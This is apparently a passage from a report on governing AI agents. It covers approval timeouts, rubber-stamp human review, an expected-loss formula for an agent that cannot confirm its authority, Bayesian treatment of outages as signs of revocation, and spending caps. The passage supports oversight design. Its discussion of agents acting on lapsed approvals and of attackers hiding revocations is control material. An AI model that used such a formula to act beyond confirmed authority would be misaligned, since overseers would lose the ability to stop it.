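A workable rule for the release agent would be to send one reminder after 15 minutes and, after 30, ask a deputy who already has the power to approve releases. After two hours, the request would expire as "unanswered". A later yes would have no effect, and the agent would have to ask again. The times are only examples, but it matters that the deputy has this power beforehand and that waiting never counts as approval.

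A quick approval can provide as little oversight as no answer, especially when dozens of requests arrive after an outage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent is in practice more independent than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit proposals, and sometimes inserting a wrong but harmless proposal to see whether reviewers notice. When an agent hands control to a person, the company should also measure how long the person takes to respond and what the agent does in the meantime.

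### An expected-loss rule

It may seem better to compare the risk of acting with the cost of waiting. Let *λ* be the average rate at which authority ends and *t* the time since the last successful check. If revocations come at random at a steady rate, the probability that the authority has gone is:

*p* = 1 − *e*^(−*λt*) ≈ *λt*, when *λt* is small

An agent that cannot confirm its authority should proceed if *p* × *L* is less than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the authority has been revoked, *L* is the loss if the agent acts without valid authority, and *C* is the cost of waiting. Suppose authority is revoked on average once in 1,000 hours and the last check was two hours ago, so *p* is about 0.2%. If *L* is $50,000, the expected loss is about $100. If waiting would cost $500, the agent could rely on the last check until about ten hours after it was made. If *L* were $5 million,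 the expected loss after two hours would already be about $10,000, and the agent should wait.

The rule applies only when there was an earlier approval. Nobody had approved version 8.6 before the approval service failed, so there is no last confirmation from which to measure *t*.

*L* should also include everything the agent could lose before the next successful check, not just the loss from one action. If the agent takes 100 such actions during the outage, each has an expected loss of $100. But they all depend on the same authority, so if it has gone, all 100 are unauthorized. The company therefore faces a 0.2% chance of losing $5 million. If customers would bear the loss while the company saved the cost of waiting, the company shouldn't weigh its savings against their losses without their agreement.

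### When silence is evidence of revocation

The calculation assumes that the outage has nothing to do with the revocation. An attacker can break that assumption. Someone who has stolen a credential, and knows that the company has revoked it, has a reason to cut the connection so that the publishing service never finds out. The missing answer is then itself a sign that the authority has gone. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability:

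odds of revocation after silence = odds before × *P*(silence if revoked) ÷ *P*(silence if still valid)

Suppose the revocation service is unreachable 0.1% of the time for ordinary reasons, and an attacker cuts the connection after half of all revocations. Losing contact is then about 500 times as likely if the agent's authority has been revoked as if it has not (50% against 0.1%). It therefore raises the probability of revocation from 0.2% (odds of 1 to 499) to about 50%, and the expected loss from $100 to about $25,000. If an attacker cuts the connection after only one revocation in 20, the probability is still about 9% and the expected loss about $4,600.

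Silence from a more reliable service is more suspicious, so an operator would be wrong to take the service's reliability as a reason to dismiss the silence as a harmless glitch. If ordinary outages were ten times rarer and attackers still cut the connection after half of all revocations, the probability would be about 91%.

Knowing what caused the outage would help in estimating the risk. An outage that affects customers around the world, like Google's, is unlikely to be an attempt to hide the revocation of one company's agent, so the original 0.2% is a fair estimate again. But Google took about an hour to post its first public notice, and an attacker who controls the company's connection could block or delay such news. A thief can also take advantage of an outage that somebody else caused.

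In the first minutes of an outage, the operator often can't tell which calculation applies. A cap is safer because it limits the loss however likely it is that the agent's authority has been revoked. If the purchasing agent can spend no more than $500 between successful checks, an attacker who cuts the connection gains at most $500 each time the agent loses contact. The company can set the cap beforehand using the expected-loss rule with a pessimistic value for *p*. If even one mistake would be unacceptable, as with deleting the customer database, the cap is zero and the agent has to wait.
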